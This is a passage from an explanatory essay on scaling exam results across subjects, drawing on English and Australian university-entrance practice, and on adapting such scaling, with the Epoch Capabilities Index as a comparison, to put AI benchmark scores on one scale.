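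Evidence from real exams is mixed. *Relative difficulty of examinations in different subjects* (Coe and colleagues, 2008) fitted the Rasch model to 33 A levels with large entries, and only one failed to fit. In this model, the simplest form of IRT, the chance of success depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. In a separate analysis of GCSEs, the exams that English students take at 16, Coe started with 37 subjects, removed ten that fitted poorly, and added some smaller ones, for a final set of 34. Latin, German, Spanish and French came out hardest, and physical education, textiles, drama and media studies easiest.

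The Dutch researchers Korobko, Glas and colleagues got a less reassuring result in 2008, which Bramley describes. They used school-leaving exams to predict students' results in subjects they had not taken. When their model assumed a single ability, it predicted that students who had mostly chosen sciences would score nearly as high in French and German as the language students actually had. Yet the science students had done clearly worse than the language students in Dutch and English, which were compulsory. The anomaly disappeared when the researchers allowed for several abilities. This matters for Australian scaling because UAC's definition of equivalence depends on the same kind of prediction about courses that students did not take.

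### When students choose their best subjects

Korobko and colleagues could check their predictions against results in two compulsory languages, but most predictions of missing results cannot be checked this way. Bramley (2016), in *The effect of subject choice on the apparent relative difficulty*, therefore used simulated students, whose results in every subject are known.

Bramley's simulation had 10,000 students and four subjects. Scores in mathematics, physics and chemistry correlated at 0.90 with one another, while art scores correlated at 0.50 with each of them. Bramley converted the scores to grades, from 8 for the top grade (A*) to 1 for the lowest (G), so that all four subjects had almost identical distributions, with an average of about 4.67, and no subject was harder than another.

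Each student then kept only their two best subjects. About 5,000 students remained in each subject, and the average grade rose to about 5.19 in the three mathematical subjects and 5.40 in art.

| Subjects chosen | Students | Average grade in the first | Average grade in the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths and physics | 1,659 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Maths and chemistry | 1,672 | 5.54 | 5.54 |
| Physics and chemistry | 1,668 | 5.52 | 5.52 |
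| Maths and art | 1,656 | 4.56 | 5.43 |
| Physics and art | 1,668 | 4.52 | 5.40 |
| Chemistry and art | 1,677 | 4.50 | 5.37 |

All four subjects were equally hard, but students who took art did nearly a grade better in it than in their other subject, so art looks easy. This gap arises because art attracts many students who are weak in the other three subjects. Someone who is poor at mathematics is probably poor at physics and chemistry too, but may well be good at art. Kelly's method treats these students' weakness in the other subjects as evidence that art is easy, so it adds about 0.21 of a grade to each of the other three and subtracts 0.64 from art. Two students with the same total would end up 0.86 of a grade apart if only one of them had taken art.

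The New South Wales rule would produce the same error. Every simulated student has two results, so art's scaled mean would equal art students' average scaled result in their other subject. They averaged about 4.53 there, compared with 5.19 for everyone who took those subjects. If the spread of grades stays the same, art's scaled mean would be about two-thirds of a grade below the other subjects' means, when it should be 0.2 of a grade above them.

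The simulation also weakens one defence of scaling. Art grades correlated at 0.48 with grades in the other subjects before the students chose, but at about 0.75 among the results that remained. A researcher who saw only those remaining results would think that art and physics measured much the same ability. Good statistical fit, such as Coe and colleagues found for A levels, is therefore weaker evidence for a single ability than it seems.

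Bramley calls the simulation greatly oversimplified, so the error in real exams may be a different size. Real students don't know in advance which subjects will go best, and some have to take a weaker one for the degree they want. In a 2007 survey of A level students, liking a subject and plans for university or a career mattered more to their choices than perceived difficulty. Plans may have little to do with a student's strengths, although people probably tend to like what they are good at. Students in New South Wales also take five or six courses, including English, so they cannot take only their two best. Bramley notes that all GCSE students take mathematics and English, which makes the scale steadier. But Bramley still expects a less popular subject to look too easy if it has little in common with the main subjects and students choose it because they are good at it. AI models that specialise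 in one kind of task could distort a benchmark scale in a similar way.

### The case for scaling anyway

Coe and colleagues defended statistical comparisons of subject difficulty against the complaint that different methods give different answers. They collected difficulty rankings from the 1970s to the 2000s and found that the disagreements between methods were much smaller than the differences in difficulty between subjects. If one method rates physics a full grade harder than media studies and another rates it slightly less than a grade harder, we still shouldn't treat the two subjects as equally difficult.

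Coe also offered a narrower way to read the results, in which a given grade in mathematics indicates more general academic ability than the same grade in English. This reading does not require a researcher to claim that mathematics is harder. It suits the ATAR, which is meant to rank students on overall achievement.

Bramley accepts that the ranking of subjects is stable over time and even between countries, but replies that all the methods assume students' results in the subjects they took are a guide to how they would have done in others. If that assumption is wrong, the methods can agree year after year and still be wrong in the same direction. The findings of Coe and colleagues are therefore good evidence that the differences do not depend on which method is used, but they cannot show what causes them.

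Leaving marks unscaled also assumes that the same mark means the same thing in every subject. That was true in Bramley's simulation, where the subjects were equally hard by design, but it cannot be true of raw marks in New South Wales, where examiners don't set papers or mark schemes to match across courses. Bramley criticises the analogy with items but allows that IRT may be one of the better approaches when an authority has to rank everyone on overall attainment, and cites work on Australian university entrance as an example. A state that needs a single ranking has to put some value on art relative to physics, and a statistical estimate at least uses evidence about the students who took each subject.

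### Why England leaves most grades alone

England has no equivalent of the ATAR. Universities make offers in terms of A level grades, and the national points tariff gives a grade the same value in every subject. Differences in difficulty between subjects therefore directly affect applicants. Ofqual measures these differences regularly but does not correct most of them.

Brylka and He (2025), in *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024*, used two methods. One is the Rasch model. The other compares students with similar earlier results and works as follows:

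1. Sort all students into ten bands of about equal size by their earlier results (primary school tests for GCSEs, and GCSE grades for A levels).
2. For each subject, calculate the average grade of its students in each band.
3. Average the ten figures, giving each band equal weight.

The result estimates the average grade the subject would have had if the whole year group had taken it. UAC considers the same hypothetical situation, but uses results from other subjects in the same year instead of from earlier exams.

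The differences are large. On the Rasch measure, Ofqual's *Inter-subject comparability in GCSEs and A levels in summer 2024* gives a gap of about 2.5 grades between the easiest and hardest A levels, excluding Chinese, whose grading was unusual. For GCSEs, the gap was about four grades. The order is also fairly stable, with GCSE subjects moving 1.1 places on average between 2023 and 2024. But Brylka and He caution that these figures alone cannot show whether a subject is graded too harshly, because teaching time, motivation and the skills a subject demands could also explain the differences.

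Ofqual decided in 2017 not to align grades across all subjects, and to act only in subjects where it found a compelling case. Its 2015 paper, *A Recent History of Regulatory Perspectives on Inter-Subject Comparability in England*, had concluded that the problem has no final theoretical answer and that any practical system is likely to have serious disadvantages.

The main test came in 2018 with A level physics, chemistry, biology, French, German and Spanish. All six were harder than average on the statistical measures, and physics was second only to Further Mathematics on the Rasch measure. Besides the statistics, Ofqual looked for evidence that severe grading did harm, support from universities and examiners, and benefits that outweighed the drawbacks, and no subject was strong on every criterion.

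The statistical evidence that physics was severely graded was strong, but there was little evidence that this did harm. Physics looked only slightly harder than chemistry, yet girls made up 22% of physics students and about half of chemistry students, so severe grading probably wasn't what kept girls out of physics. University staff most strongly supported easier grading in Spanish, the subject with the weakest statistical case. Moving subjects such as physics and chemistry to average difficulty would have required a change of 7% to 10% of the total marks, almost a whole grade, and mathematics would then have looked out of line with the sciences. Ofqual also concluded that it could not be certain what the statistics measured. It left the grading standards of all six subjects unchanged.

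It did add a safeguard against the six subjects becoming harder, which remains in Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* (2026). Exam boards compare the share of students who get at least an A with a prediction based on the students' GCSE results. In most subjects with large entries, a board's results can be up to one percentage point above or below the prediction without justification. In these six subjects, they can still be up to one point above it, but the board must justify any result below it.

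French and German GCSEs are an exception. Ofqual decided in 2019 to bring their grading closer to that of Spanish. According to Ofqual's *Grading continues as normal this summer in England*, exam boards graded both subjects more generously in 2023 and again in 2024. Boards also graded computer science more generously in 2024, because its standard had become slightly stricter over the years. ALL (2026), a statement by an association of language teachers, reports that 34.8% of German entries received one of the top three grades in 2026, up from 27.6% in 2023. The association wants further adjustments to grading in all three languages, so that students don't wrongly conclude that they are worse at languages than at other subjects.

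The two countries differ partly because a grade in England certifies what a student can do in a subject, and universities also use it to compare applicants who took different subjects. Changing physics grades to improve that comparison would change what they certify and make it harder to compare this year's students with last year's. New South Wales reports performance in certificate marks and position in the ATAR, so UAC can rescale physics without changing anyone's physics mark on the certificate.

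### Do equal ranks lead to equal results at university?

The official definition of equivalence concerns hypothetical exams, but universities want to know how applicants will do in their degrees. UAC states that a student's rank is a valid predictor of success in tertiary studies. The rank could be a valid predictor even if scaling undervalued one subject, because a two-unit course makes up at most a fifth of the ten units in a student's total.

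A sharper test would compare students with the same ATAR in the same degree, some of whom had studied art at school and others physics. If the art students consistently got better university results, the scaled marks in art would probably be too low, as in Bramley's simulation. But the result would depend on the degree. In engineering, for example, physics students have a head start whatever their general achievement, because they have already learned some of the material. Using several degrees would avoid relying on one field, but university courses also differ in their students and their marking, so their marks would need scaling too.

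## How would the Australian procedure run on benchmark scores?

Nobody appears to have applied Australian scaling to AI benchmarks, so the procedure below is hypothetical. It uses the loop that QTAC runs in Queensland, with models and benchmarks in place of students and subjects, and changes the steps that would fail on benchmark scores. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) describes the most similar published method. That method also alternates between estimating each model's ability and refitting a curve for each benchmark, but it comes from item response theory, not school exams.

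Most of the translation is direct.

| Queensland | AI benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Subject | Benchmark |
| Student | Model, at one fixed setting |
| Raw result, out of 100 | Accuracy, adjusted for guessing |
| Scaled result | Scaled score |
| Polyrank | Average of the model's scaled scores |
| All students with a result (59,919 in 2025) | All models in the table (264 in Epoch AI's) |
| English, required for an ATAR | A core benchmark, if someone required one |
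| Best five results | No safe equivalent |

### Preparing the scores

Unlike students in a subject, who sit the same exam under the same conditions, models are often tested under different conditions even on the same benchmark. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for recent models and warned that a score can move by 1 to 3 points between identical runs, and by more than 5 points when the testing software changes. They kept one setting per model, usually the one its developer featured. Epoch AI takes each model's highest score across settings, which favours models that evaluators have tried at more settings. The loop can use either rule if it applies the same one to every model.

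The next job is to correct for guessing, for which the loop can borrow Epoch AI's rescaling:

adjusted score = (score − guessing score) / (best attainable score − guessing score)

Correcting for guessing on a four-option test turns a score of 70% into (70 − 25) / 75 = 60%. This correction would not change the scaled results in Queensland's original loop, because refitting a subject's line cancels out any shift or stretch in its raw results.

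The straight line is a bigger problem, because accuracy flattens out at both ends of a benchmark. An evaluator can allow for this by fitting the line to the logit of the adjusted score. Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared seven ways of transforming scores before predicting missing ones, and chose the logit.

The guessing correction matters a great deal once scores are converted to logits. On a four-option test, scores of 28% and 40% have logits of −0.94 and −0.41, which are close together. The correction changes the scores to 4% and 20%, with logits of −3.18 and −1.39. The wider gap reflects the fact that the second model has shown much more knowledge than the first.

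The same stretching magnifies noise. On 200 four-option questions, a model that only guesses will usually score between 19% and 31%. Some models score even lower because they get no points for answers in the wrong format. Epoch AI recorded an average of 15% over 16 runs for Yi-34B-Chat on GPQA Diamond, a four-option test of graduate-level science. Correcting such a score for guessing makes it negative, and a negative score has no logit, so the evaluator has to set a minimum, perhaps 2%, and count anything lower as that minimum. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* leaves the scores uncorrected and starts each benchmark's curve at its guessing level, which avoids the stretching but requires fitting a curve instead of a line.

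### The loop, step by step

With the scores prepared, the adapted loop has six steps.

1. Start each score at its percentile rank within the benchmark, as Queensland does. If only eight models took the benchmark, these values are very coarse, but they only have to be a reasonable first guess. QTAC started its loop from several different values for a Diploma and reached the same final result.

2. Average each model's scaled scores over all its benchmarks.

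3. Shift and stretch these averages so that, across all models, they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Queensland ranks the students at this point.

4. For each benchmark, take the models that have a score on it and find the straight line that best predicts their averages from the logits of their adjusted scores.

5. Read a new scaled score for each result from the line.

6. Return to step 2, and stop when no model's average changes by more than a small amount, such as 0.001.

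Step 6 differs slightly from Queensland's stopping rule, which measures changes in places in the ranking. One place is 0.002 percentage points among 50,000 students but 0.38 percentage points among 264 models, so a rule based on places could stop the loop while the averages were still moving.

### Why ranks hide a new leader's lead

Step 3 differs most from Queensland's procedure. Ranks are coarser with a few hundred models than with tens of thousands of students, but this does little harm in the middle of the table. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos replaced every score with its rank within the benchmark, their median error in predicting hidden scores was 4.66 points, compared with 4.63 when they used logits. But a median error is a poor guide to the few models at the top, which are often the ones people care about most.

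Suppose an evaluator ranks 264 models and subtracts half a place, as in the four-student example. The leader then has a logit of 6.27 and the runner-up 5.17. This gap of 1.10 is the same however far ahead the leader is, and it is as large as the gap between the median model and one at the 75th percentile.

In a list of 17 well-known models by Ho and colleagues, GPT-5 at its high setting leads the next two models by 0.14 capability units, while o3-mini leads o1 by 0.01. If we ranked the models, each of these leads would count as one place. A university filling its courses only needs the order of the applicants, but someone measuring AI progress also needs to know how big the leads are.

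Standardising the averages preserves the models' leads over one another and, like ranking in Queensland, stops repeated averaging from drawing all the models towards the middle. But one extreme model can affect the unit of the whole scale, which can't happen with ranks.

### Which results should count

QTAC uses every result to scale the subjects, but only a student's best five scaled results count towards the ATAR. Students in the 2025 calculation had 4.8 results on average, so this rule discards little. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, however, the developers of Qwen3.5 reported scores on 40 language benchmarks, and those of Kimi K2.5 reported scores on 43. A best-five rule would discard about seven-eighths of those scores.

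The best-five rule would also reward developers for publishing more results. Suppose several equally capable models have scaled scores that vary around 60 with a standard deviation of 5. A model with five results would average about 60, one with 20 results about 66, and one with 40 about 68. Developers could raise a model's average by trying more benchmarks, and hiding the bad results would not lower it.

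Averaging all published results, as in step 2, removes the reward for simply publishing more of them, but a developer can still raise a model's average by leaving out its weakest score. The best protection is for someone other than the developer to choose which benchmarks count and to run them.

To look for this bias, Ho and colleagues compared nine recent benchmarks that leading developers had reported at least once with ten recent ones that none of them had reported. The models came out 0.12 capability units higher on the reported benchmarks. For comparison, the best models improve by about 0.55 units a year. The difference could have come from chance or from training aimed at the reported benchmarks. The result is evidence against large distortions, but the test can't detect a score that a developer measured and never published.

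Another weakness of averages is that near-copies of one benchmark count as separate pieces of evidence. Lin and Lin tested this by adding duplicates of existing benchmarks with the same scores. With equal weights, models moved an average of 1.95 places in the ranking. When Lin and Lin gave less weight to benchmarks with similar descriptions, the average fell to 0.63. Queensland uses rules to deal with overlap. For example, a student's best five subjects can't include both English and Essential English, though they can include two advanced mathematics subjects.

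### Benchmarks that few models have taken

Step 4 fits a line for each benchmark, and a line through three or four points is nearly worthless. Queensland has the same problem with small subjects, such as Music Extension (Musicology), which had eight students in 2025.

Queensland's remedy of grouping subjects that share a curriculum base works when a 70 means much the same in each subject. It could work for the 2025 and 2026 papers of the AIME mathematics competition, which follow the same format. It would fail for the tiers of FrontierMath, because the top tier is deliberately harder and combining the tiers would treat 20% on the hardest problems as no better than 20% on the easier ones. A compromise would be to give related benchmarks the same slope but let each have its own difficulty.

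If no suitable partner exists, the evaluator should leave the benchmark out until more models have taken it. Lin and Lin required at least three models per benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos required at least eight models per benchmark and 15 scores per model. Merging duplicate versions and applying both limits cut their table from 316 benchmarks to 133 and from 188 models to 84, and raised the share of filled cells from 7.6% to 23.3%. Stricter limits would have produced a fuller table but discarded more scores.

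Counting models isn't enough for very hard benchmarks. If 30 models have taken a test and 28 of them scored near zero, the line depends almost entirely on the other two. Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its adjusted scores lie between 10% and 90%, and a similar check would be useful for benchmarks.

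### Chains between distant benchmarks

The loop can only compare benchmarks that are connected through shared models, directly or through other benchmarks. In the school data, English connects the other subjects. It is compulsory in New South Wales, and Queensland students need at least a C in an English subject to get an ATAR, even if English isn't among their best five subjects. Queensland's two largest English subjects had 46,792 results in 2025, so almost every other subject there shares many students with at least one of them.

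AI has no benchmark that nearly every model takes, as nearly every Australian student takes English. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that pairs of benchmarks often had only 5 to 12 models in common, and that developers often report newer models' scores on different benchmarks from older ones. Epoch AI gives priority to the most advanced models, so its coverage of smaller ones is patchier, according to its *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

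Anthropic had this problem when it calculated its own version of the index for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. It combined hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal, with data on about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection. Only a few models and benchmarks connected the internal results to the public ones. Partly for that reason, Anthropic warned that its scores were not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

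When two benchmarks share no useful models, the comparison has to go through others. Consider a chain from WinoGrande to MMLU, from MMLU to GPQA Diamond, and from GPQA Diamond to FrontierMath. Suppose each link estimates the gap in difficulty between two neighbouring benchmarks with a standard error of 4 points on the common scale. If the errors are independent, their squares add up:

end-to-end standard error = √(4² + 4² + 4²) = √48 ≈ 6.9 points

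A 95% interval around the gap between WinoGrande and FrontierMath would be about 14 points either way, compared with 8 for a single link. If four times as many models took each pair of benchmarks, the standard error of each link would halve, and that of the whole chain would fall from about 7 points to about 3.5. Alternatively, averaging the original chain with a second, independent chain of the same quality would reduce the standard error to 4.9.

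Assuming that the errors are independent is optimistic. If the same few models, all specialised in coding, form every link, the errors may all be in the same direction, and three errors of 4 points would then add up to 12.

Weak connections can also make the loop exaggerate gaps between groups of models. Suppose 20 old models and 20 new ones have no benchmarks in common, and only two other models, both of average ability, have taken every benchmark. Each of the 40 models has five results, which correlate with one another at 0.8. In each round, averaging shrinks the differences within a group to about 84% of their previous size, but it shrinks a gap between the groups only to about 91%, because only two of the 22 models on each benchmark connect the two groups. Step 3 then stretches all the differences out again. After 40 rounds, the gap will have grown more than twentyfold relative to the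 differences within the groups, even if it arose by chance.

Queensland's ranking step has the same tendency, but its subjects share so many students that a false gap is unlikely to grow. New South Wales avoids the problem by fixing the spreads first and then solving simultaneous equations for the course means directly. Its method would be safer for benchmarks that have few models in common.

An evaluator could also stop the loop early. Lin and Lin stop theirs after six rounds, and on their full set of benchmarks, running 48 rounds made the predictions worse. A growing false gap is one possible explanation.

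### The case for a compulsory core

Evaluators' main advantage over schools is that they can fill in missing scores. They can run every available model on every benchmark, or at least run them all on a common core, whereas no state could make a student take 112 courses.

Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) set a precedent in *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* by testing 30 language models under standard conditions. Earlier evaluations had covered, on average, only 17.9% of their core tests for each model. The papers that introduced two prominent models, Google's T5 and an early model from Anthropic, had no data sets in common. The new tests raised the coverage to 96.0%, and technical problems with particular models accounted for the remaining gaps.

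More recent data show the same contrast. Lin and Lin compared scores reported by developers with those from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models itself. The developers' scores filled 10.3% of a table with 148 benchmarks, while Artificial Analysis's scores filled 64.2% of a table with 14.

A core can be as small as five benchmarks. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five that best predict a model's other scores and chose GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. The median error was 3.93 points, rising to only 4.55 when they limited the search to cheap benchmarks. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the researchers chose and tested the benchmarks on the same data and counted the five known scores as perfect predictions. In a stricter test, they predicted the scores of 27 newer models using only data from models released earlier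 and five randomly chosen scores for each new model. The median error was 4.83 points, although the known scores again counted as perfect.

A core for linking benchmarks also needs a wide range of difficulty. Even a full table wouldn't directly link WinoGrande to FrontierMath, because a model that can solve research-level mathematics gets nearly everything right on WinoGrande, and a model that does poorly on WinoGrande scores zero on FrontierMath. The core would need several benchmarks of intermediate difficulty, each with some models scoring far from both the top and bottom of the score range. English papers in New South Wales can cover the whole range because the students are all about the same age and have all studied the subject.

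The cost depends mainly on the number of runs. Five core benchmarks for 264 models would take 1,320 runs, about as many results as Ho and colleagues had in their entire data set. Running all 59 of Epoch AI's benchmarks on every model would take 15,576 runs. In 2022, Liang and colleagues spent $38,001 on access to commercial models and used about 19,500 GPU hours for the open ones. Many current benchmarks give models long tasks with software tools, which cost far more per question than the short answers common then. Choosing only cheap benchmarks for the core would save money but might leave it with few long tasks.

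Someone also has to make the core compulsory. The publisher of an index could do this by refusing to list models without core results, just as Queensland refuses an ATAR to students without a pass in English, although no authority can order developers to submit their models. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes a weaker requirement of four scores from any benchmarks in the index, so two models can qualify without having a benchmark in common.

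The harder obstacle is that outsiders can't test a closed model once its developer withdraws it, because it runs only on computers that the developer controls or authorises. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can still run it years later. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's table contained 47 closed models and 35 open-weight ones, so a core introduced now would permanently miss some of the older closed models. Access can also be limited from the start. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to vetted partners, although Epoch AI and the research organisation METR tested it before release.

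Evaluators would therefore have to run the core on each new model while it is available. For models that are no longer available, they could only use scores recorded at the time. Open-weight models from the same period could strengthen the connection between the old benchmarks and the core, because evaluators can still run them on both. The most useful ones would score neither close to zero nor close to the maximum on either.

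## How does the Epoch Capabilities Index put benchmarks on one scale?

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links benchmarks through whatever scores already exist, without a compulsory core. Epoch AI faces the same circular problem as the Australian states. As it explained at the launch, a model counts as more capable if it scores well on difficult benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as more difficult if capable models score badly on it. Epoch AI estimates capabilities and difficulties together, by searching for the values that best reproduce the observed scores.

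### One curve for every benchmark

The index uses the S-shaped curve described earlier, with the slope written as α:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Each AI model gets one number, its capability C, and each benchmark gets two, its difficulty D and its slope α.

The slope depends on how widely the tasks in a benchmark vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a model that can do one can do most of the others, so scores rise quickly as capability increases, but if the tasks run from easy to very hard, scores rise slowly. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML asks models to write machine-learning code for unusual problems, and ARC-AGI consists of abstract visual puzzles.

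| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The last row follows from the formula. The expected score is 20% when α(C − D) is −1.39 and 80% when it is +1.39, so the capabilities that produce those scores are 2.77 / α apart. ARC-AGI is better at separating two models near ECI 145, but it saturates at a lower ECI. Between ECI 165 and 175, the expected score rises from 98% to nearly 100% on ARC-AGI and from 83% to 91% on WeirdML.

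No single benchmark is useful over the whole scale. The scores below come from an earlier release of the index, in which Epoch AI compared three mathematics benchmarks. GSM8K, the easiest, consists of school word problems.

| Model | ECI | GSM8K | OTIS Mock AIME | FrontierMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-7B | 98.4 | 17% | | |
| Llama 2-70B | 116.8 | 70% | | |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 125.7 | 92% | 1% | |
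| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 130.0 | | 7% | 1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 136.3 | | 38% | 6% |
| GPT-5 (medium) | 150.0 | | 87% | 25% |

GSM8K separates the two Llama models, but GPT-4 scores near the maximum on it and almost nothing on the competition papers. Comparing Llama 2-7B with GPT-5 therefore requires linking them through models and benchmarks in between.

### The 2025 fit by least squares

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from which to estimate 179 capabilities, 38 difficulties and 38 slopes. That makes 255 unknowns, or 253 once someone has chosen the zero and the unit, so there were about five scores for each. They started with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, and a standard optimisation program then adjusted the numbers until the errors were as small as possible. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the quantity to minimise:

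sum of (expected score − observed score)² + 0.1 / (M + 2B − 2) × (sum of all α², D² and C²)

M is the number of models and B the number of benchmarks. The second part is a regularisation term, a small penalty on numbers far from zero. Without it, a model that scored 0% on everything would have no finite capability, because lowering its capability would always bring the expected scores a little closer to zero. With 179 models and 38 benchmarks, a capability of 2.65 is penalised about as much as missing one score by five percentage points.

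The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues anchored the scale to WinoGrande. If they had minimised only the squared errors, another anchor would have given the same results in different units. But they also included a penalty that depends on which numbers are close to zero, and the choice of anchor affects this. That may be why their estimates changed very slightly when they tried other anchors.

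The public scale differs from the paper's mainly in its zero point and unit size. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 1.81 in the paper became 130 and GPT-5's 2.65 became 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 index points. On that conversion, Claude 2's 1.40 should be about 120. Epoch AI's September 2026 list has it at 119.5, even though the data had grown considerably by then.

Least squares gives a single best estimate of each number, with no margin of error. Ho and colleagues added error bars by moving one estimate at a time until the quantity they were minimising rose by 5%. A long bar means the scores barely constrain that estimate, but the bars do not correspond to any stated probability.

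### The current Bayesian fit

Epoch AI has since replaced least squares with a Bayesian fit, which produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope. Before fitting, Epoch AI assumes almost nothing about capability and difficulty, treating every value from −50 to 50 on a provisional scale as equally likely. The fit uses only benchmark scores, not a model's release date, developer or training cost.

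The main addition is an explicit description of the noise in the scores. Each benchmark has its own noise level, s, which is the standard deviation of scores around the curve where the expected score is 50%. The noise shrinks towards both ends:

standard deviation = 2s × √(expected score × (1 − expected score))

With s at 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50%, 6 points at 90% and 2 points at 99%. Epoch AI combines this standard deviation with a beta distribution, which covers only values between 0 and 1, so the fit never allows for a score above 100%. The distribution also excludes exactly 0 and 1, so Epoch AI changes scores of 0% to 0.1% and scores of 100% to 99.9%.

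This changes how much a score near the top of a benchmark counts. Least squares penalises a three-point miss equally at 50% and 98%, whereas the Bayesian fit penalises it more at 98%. *A benchmark is a sensor* uses a simplified version of the index with constant noise. There, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath puts a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, but a score of 95% puts it at 176, give or take 4. The uncertainty is about five times as large at 95% because the curve is flatter there. If the noise shrinks as in Epoch AI's formula, the uncertainty at 95% is only a little over twice that at 50%. The essay cautions that constant noise is a poor assumption near the ends of the curve.

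Scores near 0% or 100% are still weak evidence, so Epoch AI requires a model to have at least four adjusted scores between 10% and 90%. A model that meets this requirement keeps all its other scores too. The fit also estimates how much slopes typically vary across benchmarks, so a benchmark with few informative scores gets a slope close to the typical one unless its own results clearly support a different slope.

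During the calculation, Epoch AI sets the zero point by making the benchmark difficulties add up to 0, and the unit by making the slopes multiply to 1. It then uses the two anchor models to convert each plausible solution to the public scale. A model's published score is its average score across these solutions, and its 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

The scores below come from a list that Epoch AI made from the data of 1 September 2026. Epoch AI calculated the list's intervals with an older technique, bootstrapping, by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data.

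| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 149.6 | 148.6 to 150.8 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B | 54.3 | 32.6 to 71.8 |

The intervals of the top four overlap almost completely, so their order means little. GPT-5.1 has a narrow interval because it is very close to one of the anchors. StableLM, a small open model from 2023, is 76 points below the nearest anchor, and its interval is 39 points wide. The newest models in the list came out in August 2026, so the list leaves out Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked first and second on its own index in early September.

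### How well the curve fits

Ho and colleagues compared the expected scores with the real ones on each benchmark. R², the share of the variation in scores that the fit accounts for, averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. Those are good results for a method that describes each model with a single number, but they come from the same scores used to estimate the curves, and they leave out the benchmarks with the least data.

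A stricter check is cross-validation, in which researchers hide a tenth of the scores, fit the curves to the rest, predict the hidden tenth, and repeat until every score has been hidden once. In this check, R² across all the scores was 0.86, and the typical error was about 10 percentage points. This R² is higher than 0.71 partly because pooling the benchmarks counts easy predictions, such as that scores will be low on FrontierMath and high on WinoGrande.

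An error of 10 points is large for a benchmark with hundreds of questions. On 200 questions, luck alone would produce a standard deviation of about 3.5 points at a score of 50%. The rest must come from differences in testing conditions and from models being better at some kinds of task than at others. In Epoch AI's earlier release, for instance, Gemini 2.5 Pro had a higher ECI than GPT-5 mini at its medium setting (146.2 versus 142.0) but scored lower on FrontierMath (10% versus 19%). These errors depend partly on which developer made the model, and *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single capability with four.

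Correlations between benchmarks partly support using one number. Epoch AI found an average rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, so they tend to rank models similarly. The median correlation between a benchmark and the ECI was 0.90, with a range from 0.46 to 0.96. That median is high partly because each benchmark's scores are used to calculate the index.

The fit doesn't depend much on the exact shape of the curve. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and in cross-validation it did about as well as the S-curve, with an R² of 0.87. The two shapes are nearly the same in the middle, where most of the information is.

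The fit is least trustworthy for new benchmarks on which every model does badly. Suppose the best model has an ECI of 160 and scores 2%. With a slope of 0.21, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 179, and with a slope of 0.08 it would be about 209. Both combinations predict the 2% score, and only results from better models could show which is right. Ho and colleagues give such benchmarks much longer error bars and suspect that their estimated difficulties are too high.

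Easy benchmarks have the opposite problem if some of their answer keys are wrong. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 110 and a slope of 0.1, a model at 160 should score 99%. If 5% of the answer keys are wrong, the model can't score above 95%, which is the expected score of a model at 139. Epoch AI rescales scores to prevent this, but only where it knows the error rate.

### What the index adds to Australian scaling

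The ECI and the Australian procedures both link tests through shared test-takers and assume that one general ability underlies all the results.

| | New South Wales | Queensland | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of a test | Scaled mean | Height of the fitted line | Difficulty |
| Spread of a test | Students' overall spread | Slope of the fitted line | Slope |
| Overall result | Total of the best ten units | Total of the best five results | Capability that best fits all scores |
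| Noise in the scores | No separate term | No separate term | One level per benchmark |
| Range of a scaled result | 0 to 50 per unit | 0 to 100 | No limits |

Difficulty in the ECI and a scaled mean both give the position of a test, but they are not quite the same. To see the difference, we can put the results of the four students from the New South Wales example through a simplified version of the ECI that sets every slope to 1, converts the scores to logits, and fixes the difficulty of Middle at 0.

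| Test | Raw mean | Scaled mean | Change | ECI-style difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70 | 45 | −25 | −1.10 |
| Middle | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 70 | 65 | −5 | −0.27 |

Hard has the highest scaled mean because the strongest students took it. But those students did slightly better on it than on Middle, so its difficulty is slightly lower than Middle's. The ECI's difficulty therefore corresponds to the change from raw mean to scaled mean, not to the scaled mean. Both methods rank the students in the same order. The students' capabilities are −0.55 for P, 0.14 for Q, 0.27 for R and 0.98 for S.

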